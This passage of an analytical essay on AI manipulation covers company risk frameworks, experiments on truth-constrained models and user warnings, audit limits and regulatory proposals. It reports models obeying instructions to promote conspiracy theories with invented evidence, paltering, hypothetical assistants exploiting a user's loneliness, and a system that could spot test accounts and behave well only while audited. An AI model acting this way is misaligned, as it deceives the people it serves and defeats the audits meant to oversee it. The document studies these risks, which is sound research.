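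If the water users had paid the widow's assistant to make a remark about the tax, the remark would probably count as a political advertisement. Publishing it in a repository would be harder, because it might make sense only alongside what the widow had just said about her husband. Publishing enough of the conversation to show the manipulation would also compromise her privacy.

### What companies count as a severe risk

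AI companies have disagreed about whether manipulation belongs among the gravest risks. OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, published in December 2023, included persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. It defined the highest level of persuasion risk by a model's power over individuals: such a model would be able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

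OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

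In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say which of the criteria persuasion failed. A sceptic would say it failed "net new", since propaganda is old. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion no longer appeared even among the risks OpenAI had set aside for further research.

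OpenAI has since put manipulation back on one of its lists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, includes harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. The framework's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so the focus has moved from individuals to the public. It sets risk levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to monitor after release rather than test for beforehand.

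Monitoring makes sense against an operator who runs hundreds of accounts through ChatGPT. It is less suited to a model that slowly learns to exploit one user's loneliness, because there may be no operator and no suspicious pattern of accounts.

Google moved in the other direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls it exploratory. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Personalised manipulation can meet this definition.

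When a reporter asked how Google was limiting this danger, a representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Those tests may not measure the most worrying kind of manipulation, since the studies by Akbulut and colleagues used only short conversations.

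Google recommends protecting a model capable of harmful manipulation against theft, but not with measures that would greatly slow innovation. It reasons that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. This argument is stronger for public propaganda than for private manipulation, because people can't organise a defence against something they don't know about.

### Instructing a model to be accurate

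Companies could also limit manipulation by restricting models to true claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory.

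When the standard version of GPT-4o was allowed to lie, its arguments for a theory raised belief by 11.9 points and its arguments against one lowered belief by 12.9. In the next experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against one still lowered belief by 11.0. The share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

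Part of the improvement came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing the other side. When it did follow them, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, which is called paltering.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence.

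| Model told to promote a theory | Obeyed | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Developers can evidently build this safeguard into a capable model, though those of the other models hadn't. Claude raised people's belief at least as much as Gemini did while making fewer than half as many false claims, so counting false claims is a poor way to measure how much a model can mislead people.

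Accuracy is a remedy for both kinds of influence, in leaflets as much as in conversations, but it does not prevent manipulation that needs no falsehoods. The widow's assistant could state the cost of the tax correctly every time and still bring it up on the evenings when she is most worried about money. An instruction to be accurate also doesn't protect users from whoever writes the assistant's instructions, since that person can leave it out.

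Corrections also worked well. When a second AI rebutted the false claims after the conversations promoting a theory, average belief fell below its original level. But the second AI had access to the first AI's exact claims, which a rival campaign would not have.

### Warning the user

A warning can help protect people from AI persuasion without anyone else seeing their conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political issues with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short paragraph warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

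The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They did not detectably reduce trust in AI generally. Because the AI usually argued against people's first answers, some of the measured change may have been extreme answers drifting back towards the middle. If so, the warnings removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

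In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take. This made no detectable difference, as the general warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. A single warning for the whole population may therefore protect people even when each of them has a different conversation. This is evidence against needing a separate remedy for personalised manipulation, at least when people know they are discussing politics.

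A longer lesson can also work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, which made them less likely to be persuaded by AI. Neither their AI literacy scores nor their trust in AI explained this effect, so it isn't clear what the lesson taught them.

These participants encountered the persuasive AI soon after the warning or lesson. The widow might see a warning when she first installs her assistant, then hear about the tax from it a year later while asking for a recipe. Nobody appears to have tested whether a warning still works in that situation. The eight-week field experiment gives some reason for doubt, since its consent form mentioned persuasive material and people still noticed only slightly more persuasion when it was happening than when it was not.

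Warnings can also make people reject good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

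Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned their misconception was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. Participants who read this warning wrote more and argued more, so it didn't simply make them lose interest.

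A politician could exploit this by telling supporters that every chatbot is biased against them. It would then be harder for an AI to manipulate those supporters, but also harder for it to correct their false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand tested only an AI with an agenda, so we don't know whether their more neutral warning would also make people resist accurate corrections.

### Why outsiders can miss a tailored slant

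Users are poor at noticing hidden persuasion, so outside audits matter. Suppose a chatbot favours opponents of a water tax in 60% of its answers, whereas an unbiased one would favour each side half the time. An auditor who opens new accounts and asks about the tax 200 times has about an 80% chance of detecting the slant. New accounts are enough for this test because the chatbot treats them the same as everyone else's.

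Suppose the chatbot slants its answers for only one type of user, defined by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether they are over 65 or have paid a bill late. Ten facts produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, types. A slant of 10 percentage points for one type averages only 10 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.01 percentage points, across all of them. To find it, the auditor would have to test each type separately, which takes about 205,000 questions. At the usual standard of statistical significance, around 50 of the types that get unslanted answers would also look slanted by chance, and she would need more questions to rule them out.

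Testing how a system responds to obvious traits is much easier. Timoneda's scripted users were enough to show that Grok changed the answers it gave liberals. But a short list of traits can't reproduce a year of conversations about grief, recipes and unpaid bills. A system might also recognise an account with no such history as a test and behave well until the test ends. The Commission's guidelines give this kind of behaviour as an example of deception.

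An auditor who finds that an AI gives users different answers hasn't proved manipulation. A pensioner and a landlord may need different answers about a tax because only the pensioner qualifies for a discount. The auditor can judge a slant that everyone receives from one answer, but to judge a tailored slant she has to decide whether each person's answer serves that person's interests.

Auditors could do better with access to the system itself. They could ask the same question with the system's memory of a user switched on and off, read its standing instructions, and find out what the company had trained the model to maximise. Volunteers could also donate their conversations, though they would probably withhold the most revealing ones.

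The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and gives approved researchers access to some of their data. Enforcing that access can be difficult. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and keeping an inadequate advertising repository.

Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, suggests a different kind of internal scrutiny, by review boards modelled on the ethics committees that approve university research. Cheong thinks eliminating AI manipulation is unrealistic, partly because it can arise unintentionally. A board could question a plan to train an assistant on its users' approval before any user was harmed, whereas an outside audit could find the problem only after harmful answers had appeared.

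### Rosenberg's limits on the feedback loop

In several essays and papers, Rosenberg has proposed that governments ban or strictly limit the use of the feedback loop for persuasion. He would also restrict the use of facial expressions, voices and other signs of emotion for this purpose, and require an AI agent to tell users when it is promoting something for a third party.

These proposals apply to conversations and would not affect ordinary propaganda. However, a general ban on feedback loops would also make useful assistants worse, because they rely on the same loop. A maths tutor sets a goal, checks a pupil's answer, works out what she has misunderstood and tries another explanation. A chatbot that helps someone stop smoking has to persuade them, and it will do a poor job if it can't change its approach after a bad week.

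Rosenberg can reply that he is concerned with loops that serve someone other than the user. This distinction is sensible, but it requires regulators to establish whom the system serves, which the messages alone may not reveal. An assistant could suggest a cheaper water meter in the same words whether it was helping the widow save money or earning a commission.

A ban on feedback loops might also leave political chatbots with most of their persuasive power, since the experiments suggest that it comes more from the number of claims they make than from adapting to the person. The case for restrictions is stronger for fraud and companion apps, where knowing the person probably helps more.

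A narrower rule would restrict how a system may use its memory. The widow's assistant could remember that she worries about money and use this when she asks for help with her budget, but not when it delivers a message from a sponsor. The rule would preserve most useful personalisation and cover the water users' scheme. It would not cover an assistant with no sponsor that had learned to exploit her worries because doing so earned her approval.
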